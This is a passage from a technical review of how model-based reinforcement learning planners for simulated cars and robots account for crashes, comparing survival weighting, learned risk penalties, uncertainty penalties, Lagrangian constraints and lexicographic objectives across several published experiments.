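Rewards can also drop abruptly to a penalty, since a vehicle may earn full progress reward until the step before it crashes. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020) argue in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a single reward model handles such abrupt changes poorly. They replaced it with a model that learns only how dangerous the states near a failure are. Their agent learned to balance a pole on a cart in fewer steps than several standard algorithms, but those algorithms did not use a learned model, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting penalties and ordinary rewards together was the problem.

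Smoothing needs care with a crash penalty because the penalty always falls on the last step. Lee and colleagues intend smoothing to preserve the total reward, but their code doesn't do this at the end of an episode. When it averages over nine steps, it repeats the last reward past the end, so a final penalty of 100 becomes a total of about 167. Their exponential method spreads rewards only to later steps. At their usual setting, it keeps 70 of the 100 and loses the rest to steps after the episode has ended. In the obstacle example with both the penalty and termination, a designer who set C at 4 would get an effective penalty of 2.8, and the planner would drive on.

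## How can a planner be made to count crashes correctly?

A planner's score for a plan should include both the penalty for a crash and the later rewards that the crash cuts off, within the planning horizon and beyond it. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, combine them in one formula for a simulated car:

J = Σ γᵏ Sₖ rₖ + γᴴ S_H V − Wρ

The sum runs over the H predicted steps, numbered from k = 0, and rₖ is the predicted reward at step k. Sₖ is the probability that the episode is still going when step k begins. The planner computes it by multiplying the continuation probabilities of all earlier steps. V is the end-of-horizon value, ρ is the plan's predicted collision risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and the risk weight W is the number of points subtracted for a risk of 1.

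Weighting predicted rewards by Sₖ corrects for a model that doesn't end the episode at a crash, because rewards after a likely crash then count for little. V accounts for crashes beyond the planning horizon if it is lower for states that lead to them. The charge Wρ adds the crash penalty when the predicted rewards omit or understate it. None of the three helps if the model fails to predict the crash.

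In the earlier example, an obstacle is eight steps ahead of a planner with a 10-step horizon. Driving on earns 1 per step, braking earns 0.5, and the expected reward after the horizon is another 20 if the vehicle has not crashed. This time, the model gives the crash a probability p. Qu and colleagues define ρ as the average, over all predicted steps, of the probability that a collision has happened by that step. A crash at step 8 counts at steps 8, 9 and 10, so ρ is 0.3p, and a risk weight of 50 makes the penalty 15p. Without discounting, braking scores 25.

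| What the score includes | Score for driving on | Brakes if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and end-of-horizon value | 30 | never |
| The same, weighted by survival | 30 − 22p | 23% |
| Survival and a penalty of 10 in the reward | 30 − 32p | 16% |
| Survival and a risk charge | 30 − 37p | 14% |
| Survival, penalty and risk charge | 30 − 47p | 11% |

Survival weighting alone can make this vehicle brake, because it would lose up to 22 points of future reward in a crash. If every step instead gives −1, whether the vehicle drives or brakes, and the future is worth −20, the same weighting makes crashing score better. Driving on then scores −30 + 22p before any penalty, compared with −30 for braking. The penalty of 15p is too small to cancel the gain of 22p, and W would have to exceed about 73 to make braking score higher.

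### Counting a crash twice

In the last row of the table, the penalty in the reward and the risk charge cover the same crash. This does no harm if the designer chose W with the penalty already in place. But if the designer calculated the penalty from an acceptable crash risk and then added a risk charge, the vehicle in the example would brake at a predicted risk of 11% instead of the intended 16%.

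To count a crash only once, a designer can train the reward model on rewards that exclude the crash penalty and apply the penalty only through Wρ. The end-of-horizon value can also count the penalty a second time. If the code gives crashed states a value that already includes the penalty, as Thomas and colleagues' algorithm does, the planner should not also subtract it from the reward.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their planner penalises colliding plans twice. They show three dangerous scenes in which the planner rejected the plan suggested by a policy that imitates an expert. The planner's own plan scored 16.6, 37.3 and 14.5 points higher, and the risk penalty accounted for 3.5, 2.4 and 7.8 of those points. In all three scenes, that plan would still have scored higher on predicted return alone.

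### Predicting when the episode ends

The survival weights need a model that predicts termination, and planning software doesn't always include one. For example, Hansen, Su and Wang didn't announce support for episodic tasks in the public code for *TD-MPC2*, a successor to the planner TD-MPC, until April 2025.

Hansen, S V and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, had already needed it for Puppeteer, a system that controls a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. In its visual tasks, such as running along a corridor or jumping over gaps, the reward is proportional to forward speed. An episode ends after 500 steps or when any part of the body except the feet touches the floor. A humanoid that falls therefore loses mainly the rewards it would have earned afterwards, and a planner that ignored termination would score it as if it were still running.

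Puppeteer adds a termination predictor to TD-MPC2. The predictor estimates the probability that the episode ends at each predicted state and action, and it learns from recorded endings together with the rest of the model. The true endings are known during training, so value targets can be cut off exactly. Planning relies on noisy predictions, and Hansen and colleagues found that using them to cut off a predicted sequence can make its estimated value vary widely. They therefore use soft truncation, which shrinks the weight on later rewards and values as the predicted termination probabilities accumulate.

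Suppose a plan earns 1 per step and has a predicted 20% chance of a fall at each step. Puppeteer plans only 3 steps ahead and discounts at 0.97, so about 91% of the score of a plan without falls comes from the end-of-horizon value, V. A rule that ends the episode when the predicted probability passes 50%, like the one Ha and Schmidhuber used for their *Doom* agent, would never trigger at 20% and would score the plan at 33.3. Multiplying by the survival probabilities, as in the formula above, gives about 18.0. With such a short horizon, the survival weight on V matters far more than the weights on the three rewards.

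No published ablation measures the effect of the termination predictor alone. Hansen and colleagues varied the training data, replaced planning with a learned policy and tried additional pretraining, but they kept the predictor throughout and also added it to the TD-MPC2 baseline. They report that the baseline's movements became highly unrealistic when the task didn't terminate on contact with the floor. This observation is about the task's termination rule, so it doesn't show how much predicting termination helps the planner.

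### Whose future does the end-of-horizon value describe?

Short-horizon planners depend on V because long predictions take a lot of computation and are often inaccurate. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (TD-MPC) learns V together with the model. Qu and colleagues instead train V to match an expert driver's value function at every recorded state, regardless of who was driving. Most of their recordings come from bad drivers or contain deliberate mistakes, so returns from those drives would give a state a low value merely because a bad driver passed through it.

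An expert's value function V is suited to identifying irrecoverable states, since it should be low only where even an expert would probably crash. But it also assumes that an expert drives after the planning horizon. If the planner drives worse than the expert, V will be too high in states that need skill to escape.

V also has no training examples from after a crash, because the recordings end at the crash. Its output for a crashed state is therefore a guess, and S_H must remove it from the score.

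### Why a penalty in the predicted rewards can be too weak

SAFER's main experiments use CARLA, a driving simulator. The reward is at most 1 per step, and a collision subtracts 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, so a crash at 9 m/s subtracts 10. The planner predicts 16 steps of a tenth of a second each. Only one step's reward includes the penalty, and Qu and colleagues argue that little of it may reach the plan's score.

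Discounting is a small part of the problem, because the discount factor of 0.985 removes at most a fifth of the penalty within the horizon. Survival weighting can remove more if the continuation predictor and the reward model place the crash at different steps. Suppose the continuation predictor gives the episode a 10% chance of surviving step 7, while the reward model places the penalty of 10 at step 8. The penalty then lowers the score by only 1.

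The reward model must also recognise a rare event. SAFER's model averages rewards on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks rare penalties, as in DreamerV3. If steps that look alike give a reward of 0.7 nine times in ten and −10 the tenth time, the true average is −0.37, but the model estimates about +0.27. SAFER averages this estimate with a second one, calculated from predicted quantities such as speed and the size of the terminal penalty, so the final error may be smaller.

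#### The cumulative collision target

SAFER avoids these losses with a separate risk predictor that has a simpler task. It estimates whether a collision has happened by each predicted step. If a collision occurs at step 12 of 16, the correct label is "no" for the first 11 steps and "yes" for the last five, so the crash gives the predictor five positive examples instead of one. Its predictions bypass both the discount and the survival weights.

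The cumulative target also penalizes an early crash more than a late one. With W at 50, a collision predicted with certainty carries a penalty of 50 points at the first step, about 28 at the eighth and about 3 at the last. A small error in timing changes the penalty but doesn't remove it. If the predictor places a crash at step 12 instead of step 8, the penalty falls from about 28 to about 16.

Because a collision ends the episode in the CARLA recordings, ordinary training samples would show it only at the last predicted step. Qu and colleagues added samples that start at every step before an episode ends, so that the predictor also learns to recognise imminent crashes.

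#### The twentyfold weight on collisions

Collisions are still rare among the training samples, so a positive example counts 20 times as much as a negative one in the predictor's loss. This keeps the predictor from doing well by always answering no, but it also changes what its output means. If a fraction q of indistinguishable situations end in a collision, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

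20q / (20q + 1 − q)

A true risk of 1% becomes an output of 17%, and a true risk of 5% becomes 51%. For small risks, a weight of 50 on these outputs acts almost like a weight of 1,000 on the true probability. So a designer can't use W as the crash penalty in the break-even formula without first correcting the outputs.

#### Braking must not raise the predicted risk

Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so many recorded collisions follow hard braking. A predictor trained on these recordings could learn that braking is a sign of a crash and lead the planner to avoid braking. But braking does help in the CARLA recordings. When the expert would brake for a hazard, cars that brake collide within the next 1.6 seconds about half as often as those that don't.

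To prevent the mistake, Qu and colleagues copy each recorded sequence, lowering the acceleration command but keeping the steering the same. The model predicts both sequences, and training penalises the risk predictor if its output is higher for the copy. This doesn't require knowing what would really have happened at the lower acceleration. The penalty can change only the risk predictor, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the original drive look more dangerous.

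The rule is wrong when braking causes the crash. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, the researchers used traffic that replays recorded drives and doesn't react to the car, so the car can be hit from behind when it slows down. They dropped the rule there when they trained the system further on its own driving.

#### Why is the risk weight 50?

Qu and colleagues chose W so that a collision predicted with certainty from the first step would lower a plan's score by about the whole discounted return of a good plan. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.985, that return can't exceed about 67, and the good plans in their examples score between 35 and 59.

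The reported results cover only weights of 0 and 50, so they don't show whether 20 or 200 would work better. In MetaDrive, the weight stayed at 50, and the car earned a higher reward than with any other method compared. However, it crashed in 18.6% of ordinary test scenarios, compared with 15.1% to 16.0% for three methods that train on scenarios chosen to challenge the driver.

### What the extra risk charge changed

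Qu and colleagues tested two versions of the planner in CARLA, using the same trained model and changing only the risk weight. They ran each version on 76 routes with three random seeds per route, for a total of 228 episodes per version. The driving score is the fraction of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

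| | W = 0 | W = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.620 | 0.702 |
| Routes completed without a collision | 38.2% | 50.4% |
| Fraction of the route completed | 0.965 | 0.978 |
| Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | 20.6 | 12.7 |
| Vehicle collisions per 100 km | 31.7 | 28.3 |
| Episodes ended because the car was stuck | 7.0% | 4.8% |

The driving score rose by 0.082 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.131). Most of the gain came from fewer pedestrian collisions. Vehicle collisions also fell, but by less than the variation between seeds. The car did not get stuck more often, so there is no sign that the penalty made it safer by keeping it still.

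The planner with W at 0 already accounted for crashes through a crash penalty in its reward, survival weights and an end-of-horizon value, so the comparison measures the benefit of an extra risk penalty. A planner that didn't account for crashes at all might gain much more from adding one.

A system can reach this level of safety without a separate crash penalty. DreamerV3, which has none, got a driving score of 0.82 after training on an enlarged set of recordings. The complete SAFER system scored 0.80 after training on the same recordings and on its own driving. The difference in score was not significant, but DreamerV3 hit 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km and SAFER hit 5.5. TD-MPC2, also trained on those recordings, scored only 0.43 and got stuck in 53% of episodes.

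### Why planners choose plans that look too good

A planner tends to overestimate whichever plan it selects, even if its model overestimates and underestimates plans equally often. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse, and the planner's preference for plans whose crashes its model misses is one case of it. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 on average.

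Qu and colleagues also bound how much a planner can lose this way. Let e be the model's error, its score for a plan minus the plan's true score. The planner chose its plan because the model scored it at least as high as the truly best one. If the chosen plan is in fact worse, the errors must make up the whole difference, so

true loss ≤ e(chosen plan) − e(best plan)

The bound depends only on the errors on these two plans. These errors can come from any part of the model. Evers (2026) notes that TD-MPC-type planners can exploit errors in the predicted states, rewards or values.

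The risk penalty is also a prediction, so the planner favours plans whose risk the model underestimates. SAFER's crashes fit this pattern. On recorded collisions by other drivers, once impact was one second away, the risk predictor put the chance of a crash within 1.6 seconds above 50% in at least 95% of cases. In the final tests, the complete system had 68 collisions while moving. During the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the predicted risk of the chosen plan ever exceeded 50% in only 4% of the vehicle collisions and 5% of the pedestrian collisions.

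The median predicted risk before these 68 collisions stayed below 2%, which adds less than 1 point to the charge. The predictor still usually ranked the moments before a crash as riskier than ordinary driving, but its outputs were too small to change the plan.

The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the test on recorded collisions used training data and an earlier version of the predictor. There is also a selection effect, because the planner usually avoids crashes that the predictor flags. The predictor gave the imitation policy's plan a risk above 50% at 315 moments. The planner nearly always found an alternative with a low predicted risk, and 92% of those moments passed without a collision in the next three seconds.

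### Recording failures on purpose

A model can't learn what a crash looks like from driving without crashes, and a planner searches for actions that competent drivers seldom take. Qu and colleagues therefore deliberately produced failures in simulation. Their first set of recordings has 22 million steps and 30,566 collisions. The expert drove 45% of the steps but caused only about 5% of the collisions. Nearly all the other collisions came from 13 partly trained drivers with random noise added to their actions.

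The expert also makes scripted mistakes. In one, the car keeps its throttle for 0.5 to 1 second after the expert would have braked, but only if it can still stop in time. The data include the expert's preferred action at every step, so they show both where a mistake leads and how to recover from it.

The researchers analysed 21,287 recorded collisions, of which only 2,896 involved pedestrians. They then added 6.5 million steps, some with pedestrians who walk in front of the car, and retrained the system. Per 100 km, the retrained system hit 5.5 pedestrians instead of 8.8, and 16.0 vehicles instead of 20.6. However, the car got stuck more often, in 11.0% of episodes instead of 6.6%. The driving score rose from 0.768 to 0.801, but this increase was not significant.

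Other drivers' failures don't cover every situation the planner creates. A million steps of training on its own driving had earlier raised the score from 0.702 to 0.768. Updating only the part of the model that predicts future states brought the score to 0.719 and did not reduce pedestrian collisions, so the reward and risk predictors needed the new experience too. The extra training brought no improvement in two towns where the system had never trained.

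### Model uncertainty is a poor substitute for crash risk

Recording failures is expensive, so designers sometimes penalize plans for the model's uncertainty instead. They commonly measure uncertainty by how much several models trained on the same data disagree. The penalty discourages the planner from relying on predictions that may be wrong, but it can also penalize plans that go nowhere near danger.

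In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances with lidar, a laser sensor, and could not directly observe how the obstacles moved. A collision brought a penalty of 5 and ended the episode. The planner compared 50 plans of 10 steps by their final distance from the goal, with a small penalty for effort, so its basic score left out both the crash penalty and termination.

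Wang then added one of four risk terms to the score, keeping the model and the planner the same. Each version ran 200 episodes from the same 200 starting layouts, and the figures below are the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Risk weight | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
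| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Penalizing uncertainty did not reduce crashes and may have increased them. If the groups are treated as independent, the rise from 26% to 34% is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The 20-point gap between the uncertainty penalty and the learned predictor at a weight of 5 is much clearer.

Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06. Wang explains that the models predicted an obstacle well once the robot had observed it, but their predictions differed more in open areas with little training data. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore move out of open space and into a narrow gap between obstacles, where the models predict well.

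These results also give some idea of how adding a crash cost affects a planner that had none, which the CARLA comparison did not test. The learned predictor was a small network trained on about 50,000 examples labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. It nearly halved the collision rate, and raising its weight from 1 to 5 added little benefit.

The distance measure did best, but this task defines a collision by distance, and the measure could compare each predicted position with a map of the obstacles' current positions. A real vehicle would have to estimate that map from its sensors. Wang doesn't report how often the robot reached its goal in this comparison, so some of the fall to 1% could come from the robot keeping away from obstacles but reaching its goal less often.

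Better predictions did little to make up for the missing crash penalty. With 400 training episodes instead of 25, one model's prediction error fell by about 70%, but its collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%. When a planner scores plans almost entirely by distance from the goal, predicting crashes more accurately has little effect on which plan it chooses.

Wang limits the finding to tasks where the agent can't observe everything and a small change in action can cause a collision. Uncertainty penalties work better when the agent observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth. Wang recommends checking any signal against recorded collisions before using it as a risk penalty. In this task, uncertainty ranked a collision state above a safe one only 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the learned predictor, so the check would have ruled out uncertainty before the robot moved.

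## When should a constraint replace a fixed penalty?

A fixed penalty determines how much reward the agent loses for each crash, but the designer finds out how often the agent crashes only by testing it. The same is true of SAFER's risk penalty, which has a fixed weight of 50. Designers often have a clearer idea of the crash rate they can accept than of how large the penalty should be. With a constraint, they specify that rate and the training algorithm sets the penalty.

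OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead of setting the fine before training, and the fine rises until the car meets that rate.

### The permitted crash rate

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, measured separately from the reward, and a limit on it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policy as the one with the highest return among those that respect the limit:

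maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and costs aren't discounted, J_c(π) is the probability that an episode ends in a crash.

On the three-option drive, fast driving crashes on 1% of trips, slow driving on 0.1% and parking never. If crashes are limited to 0.1% of trips, the best policy is to drive slowly. A fixed penalty of 10,000 per crash gives the same result. But if the designer later multiplies the progress reward by ten, the penalty needed to make slow driving the better choice over fast driving rises from about 2,171 to about 21,711. The vehicle with the fixed penalty then starts driving fast, while the one with the limit still drives slowly.

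A limit also gives the agent no reason to reduce its risk further once the limit is met, whereas a penalty always does. If the designer permits a crash rate of 1% and fast driving stays within it, the vehicle will drive fast even if that earns only 0.01 more than driving slowly.

### How the multiplier finds a price

Most algorithms for constrained problems turn the limit back into a penalty, which they adjust during training. They use a function called the Lagrangian:

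L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The number λ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_c − d is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. So if any policy meets the limit, the policy that maximises L against this opponent solves the constrained problem.

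For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. What remains is J_r − λJ_c, the ordinary return with a crash penalty of λ, so a standard algorithm can train the agent. After each round of training, the program measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit, falls while the cost is below it, and never drops below zero. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0 (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025, *Position*).

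Suppose the limit on the three-option drive is 0.2%, λ starts at 0, η is 50,000, and the vehicle finds the best policy for the current λ before each update.

| Update | λ before the update | Best policy | Crash rate | Change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 to 2,000 | fast | 1% | +400 |
| 7 to 11 | 2,400 to 2,200 | slow | 0.1% | −50 |
| 12 | 2,150 | fast | 1% | +400 |
| 13 to 20 | 2,550 to 2,200 | slow | 0.1% | −50 |
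| 21 | 2,150 | fast | 1% | +400 |

From update 12 onwards, the vehicle drives fast in one round out of nine, and its crash rate averages exactly 0.2%, but none of the individual policies has that rate. If training stops on a fast round, the final policy crashes five times as often as the limit allows. The correct solution is a single policy that randomly chooses fast driving on one trip in nine, for an expected dense reward of about 82.1.

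The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this oscillation, and adds that the policy violates its constraint if λ reacts too slowly. It describes a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who borrowed from industrial controllers. The basic rule only accumulates past excesses, but their update also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulated tasks.

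Ramirez and colleagues note that if the multiplier never stops growing, the agent probably can't meet the limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies this idea to individual states in a driving task, with a network that learns a separate multiplier for each state. The ideal multiplier is zero where the constraint has no effect, finite at the edge of the safe region, and infinite where no policy can satisfy the constraint, as in an irrecoverable state.

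### When the matching penalty doesn't pick the safe policy

Even if a designer knew the final λ in advance, using it as a fixed penalty would not always give the same policy as the constraint. Massiani and colleagues show this with a small example. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to failure on the next step. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01.

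Let θ be the probability of the risky action. The failure comes one step later, so the discounted risk is 0.1θ, and θ can be at most 0.1 under the limit. Since the reward grows with θ, the best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

With a penalty p instead of the limit, the expected return is

θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the agent should always take the risky action, and if p is above 10, it never should. At 10, the return is zero whatever θ is. An agent that fails every time then scores the same as one that respects the limit, so nothing in the penalised problem leads training to 0.1. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 0.1, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

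The example assumes that the agent chooses only once. If an agent that stays put chooses again at every step, with the same probability each time, the limit allows a θ of only about 0.091, but a penalty of 10 still produces a tie.

Discounting makes this limit much looser than it looks. A limit of 0.01 on discounted risk allows a failure in one episode out of ten, because discounting reduces each failure to a tenth of its weight. A designer who cares about the actual crash rate should therefore apply the limit to undiscounted crashes, as Ray and colleagues do in their experiments.

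For problems with finitely many states and actions, a theorem called strong duality guarantees that some penalty makes at least one solution of the constrained problem optimal. However, other policies that are optimal under that penalty may exceed the limit. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk, unlike the zero-risk tasks that their threshold theorem covers.

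That conclusion does not hold for every task. For the vehicle that chooses its own speed v and crashes with probability 0.01v², a limit of 0.25% allows half speed, which is also the best choice at a penalty of 10,000. No other speed ties with it, because each equal increase in speed adds more risk than the one before. A limit of 0.1% on the three-option drive also avoids a tie, since slow driving meets it exactly and is the best choice over a wide range of penalties. The tie appears when the solution must mix two policies, as it does at 0.2%.

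If the agent can't mix policies, a fixed penalty may miss the constrained solution whatever its coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. If the penalty coefficient is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If the coefficient is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At exactly 1, the two ends tie, and the constrained solution between them is still not a minimum. The basic multiplier update oscillates on this problem and doesn't converge. Ramirez and colleagues found the solution at every limit they tested only after adding a damping term.

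### Safety Gym had no fixed-penalty baseline

Ray and colleagues tested constrained algorithms on the 18 Safety Gym tasks with hazards, where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost but doesn't end the episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. The cost limit was 25 per episode. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to ordinary PPO. Excess cost is how far the average cost exceeds the limit.

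| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The multiplier came close to enforcing the limit but reduced the return by more than two thirds. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update, kept more of the return but went well over the limit. On the four-legged robot tasks, PPO with a multiplier had an average return of zero, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk. So an agent trained with a constraint can still end up learning nothing useful.

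The ordinary algorithms received no information about costs, so these results don't show whether a constraint beats a good fixed penalty. Massiani and colleagues cite the benchmark as a success for penalty methods over constrained ones such as Constrained Policy Optimization, but the penalties that did well were the adjustable multipliers. Nangue Tasse and colleagues later had fewer failures with their learned penalty than with two constrained methods.

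Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalties with multipliers, though in supervised learning. A classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The average was 54% or less with the 14 smallest and 75% or more with the six largest. They also used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating a multiplier, and 15 of them brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. With the multiplier, accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target.

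The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. It argues that tuning a penalty takes more training runs because only a narrow range of penalties works, while a wide range of step sizes for the multiplier does. In a second task, which required removing half of a network's parameters, the search for a penalty took seven runs. The multiplier added only 2% to 5% to the time of each run. Crash rates are harder to measure than the quantities constrained in these two tasks, so the advantage may be smaller in reinforcement learning.

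### A quadrotor that never reached its target

Penalties appear to do much worse in a comparison of path planners from *BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum et al., 2025), which flew a simulated quadrotor to a target among 3 to 15 obstacles. Its planner samples many plans and averages them, weighting each plan in proportion to e^(−J/T), where J is the plan's cost. The temperature T sets how strongly low-cost plans dominate the average.

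One version added a flat penalty of 1,000 for violating a constraint. It never reached the target, and collisions rose quickly as Ezeji and colleagues added obstacles. BC-MPPI instead multiplied each plan's weight by a learned estimate of the probability that the plan satisfied the constraints, and it reached the target every time. The researchers conclude that penalties are inadequate for hard safety requirements.

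The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. Ezeji and colleagues report results for only one penalty value and don't mention tuning it. The failure also doesn't look like simply the result of a penalty that was too small or too large. If it was too small, the quadrotor should have flown through the obstacles to the target, and if it was too large, the quadrotor should have kept clear of them. Instead, it stayed far from the target and still came close to the obstacles. A flat penalty has no effect when every sampled plan incurs it equally. That might explain some collisions, but it doesn't explain why the quadrotor failed even in the simplest scenarios.

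BC-MPPI is also a penalty method, because multiplying a plan's weight by a probability P is equivalent to adding −T ln P to its cost. The weighting rule has no limit on expected cost and no multiplier, so the test compared two penalties of different shapes. The learned constraint model was also weak, explaining only about 8% of the variance on test data.

### Planning under a predicted cost limit

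*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, a planner that uses a cost limit. SPOWL extends TD-MPC2 with models that predict the cost of each step and the costs beyond the three-step planning horizon. In the usual version of this approach, the planner discards every plan whose predicted cost exceeds a fixed limit, then picks the remaining plans with the highest predicted return.

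Latyshev and colleagues found it hard to set that limit. When the cost estimate covered the long term, a low limit stalled learning because nearly all of an untrained agent's plans looked too dangerous, but higher limits led to many more violations. When the estimate covered only the next three steps, even a limit of 1 was loose, since an agent could incur a cost of 1 every three steps, or about 70 in a 200-step episode.

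SPOWL therefore adjusts the limit as it goes. It also uses a multiplier to train a cautious policy, and predicts the cost and return of the plans this policy suggests. The planner keeps a plan only if its predicted cost is no higher than the average of those suggestions and its predicted return is no lower. SPOWL then takes the planned action only if its estimated values for cost and return are both at least as good as those of the policy's choice.

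The table compares average return and cost per episode on three Safety Gym tasks after 5 million steps. Ordinary TD-MPC2 ignores cost.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | PPO with a multiplier, limit 25 | PPO with a multiplier, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-free point robot, reach goals | return 26.9, cost 1.5 | return 27.5, cost 52.3 | return 14.5, cost 19.7 | return 8.5, cost 13.5 |
| Same robot, press buttons | return 10.0, cost 5.4 | return 33.4, cost 103.3 | return 3.7, cost 33.6 | return 0.2, cost 43.7 |
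| Four-legged robot, reach goals | return 19.0, cost 0.3 | return 27.9, cost 72.6 | return 0, cost 21.8 | return 0, cost 0 |

On the first task, adding the predicted cost removed nearly all the violations with almost no loss of return. On the button task, it reduced the agent's return by 70%. Writing a limit into the problem didn't guarantee that the agent would meet it. PPO with a limit of 2 exceeded that limit on both tasks with the point robot, and on the third task it met the limit by achieving nothing.

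Latyshev and colleagues didn't test TD-MPC2 with a fixed penalty for unsafe contact. Their results are good evidence that a planner should predict costs, but they don't show whether those predictions work better with a limit than with a penalty.

### Ranking safety strictly above the task

A designer who doesn't want to choose a penalty size or a constraint limit can rank the objectives instead. With a lexicographic objective, the agent first maximises safety and considers the task only to choose between equally safe policies. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for this that learn a separate value for each objective. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest task value.

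This can favour inaction as strongly as a huge penalty does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the underlying preference as an axiom called Safety First, which ranks any prospect with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, below every safe prospect. On the three-option drive, parking is the only option that never crashes, so it is always best, even for a vehicle that would crash once in a billion trips. No gamble between finishing and crashing is as good as parking, so there is no break-even crash probability.

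The tolerance can get the vehicle moving. If the vehicle decides once, at the start, and may accept up to 0.2 percentage points more risk than the safest option, it will drive slowly, as it would under a limit of 0.2%. The tolerance and the limit differ when the safest option is itself risky. For a vehicle already in fast traffic, even the safest option might carry a 0.5% chance of a crash. The vehicle then can't meet a limit of 0.2%, but the tolerance still lets it choose among options with a risk of up to 0.7%. Skalse and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer needn't know in advance how safe the agent can be.

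However, a tolerance that applies to every action can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first objective is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points per action could increase discounted risk by as much as 10 percentage points. Some earlier methods for lexicographic tasks could also fail to reach the goal state, as Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*.

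### The case for keeping a penalty

A fixed penalty is attractive mainly because it is simple. Any standard algorithm can use it, there is no multiplier to oscillate, and the objective stays the same throughout training. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, concede that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They also think a penalty suits a quantity that the designer wants to discourage but has no clear threshold for.

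Latyshev and colleagues' experiments show that a limit can be as hard to choose as a penalty. Rare crashes also make a limit hard to enforce. With a limit of 0.2% and batches of 32 trips, a vehicle exactly at the limit has no crash in 94% of batches. In the earlier example with η at 50,000, each of those batches would lower λ by 100, and a batch with one crash would raise it by about 1,460. A smaller η or larger batches would steady λ but slow its response to a dangerous policy. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalised objective is just as noisy. That is true of the agent's learning, but the noise doesn't change a fixed penalty as it changes λ.

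Separating cost from reward doesn't ensure that the cost measures the right thing. If the cost function omits near misses, for example, an agent can meet its limit while repeatedly coming close to hitting pedestrians. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what the designer wants. They answer that people can help train cost functions as well as reward functions, and that a rule against striking people carries over from one task to the next more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

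### Which approach fits which task

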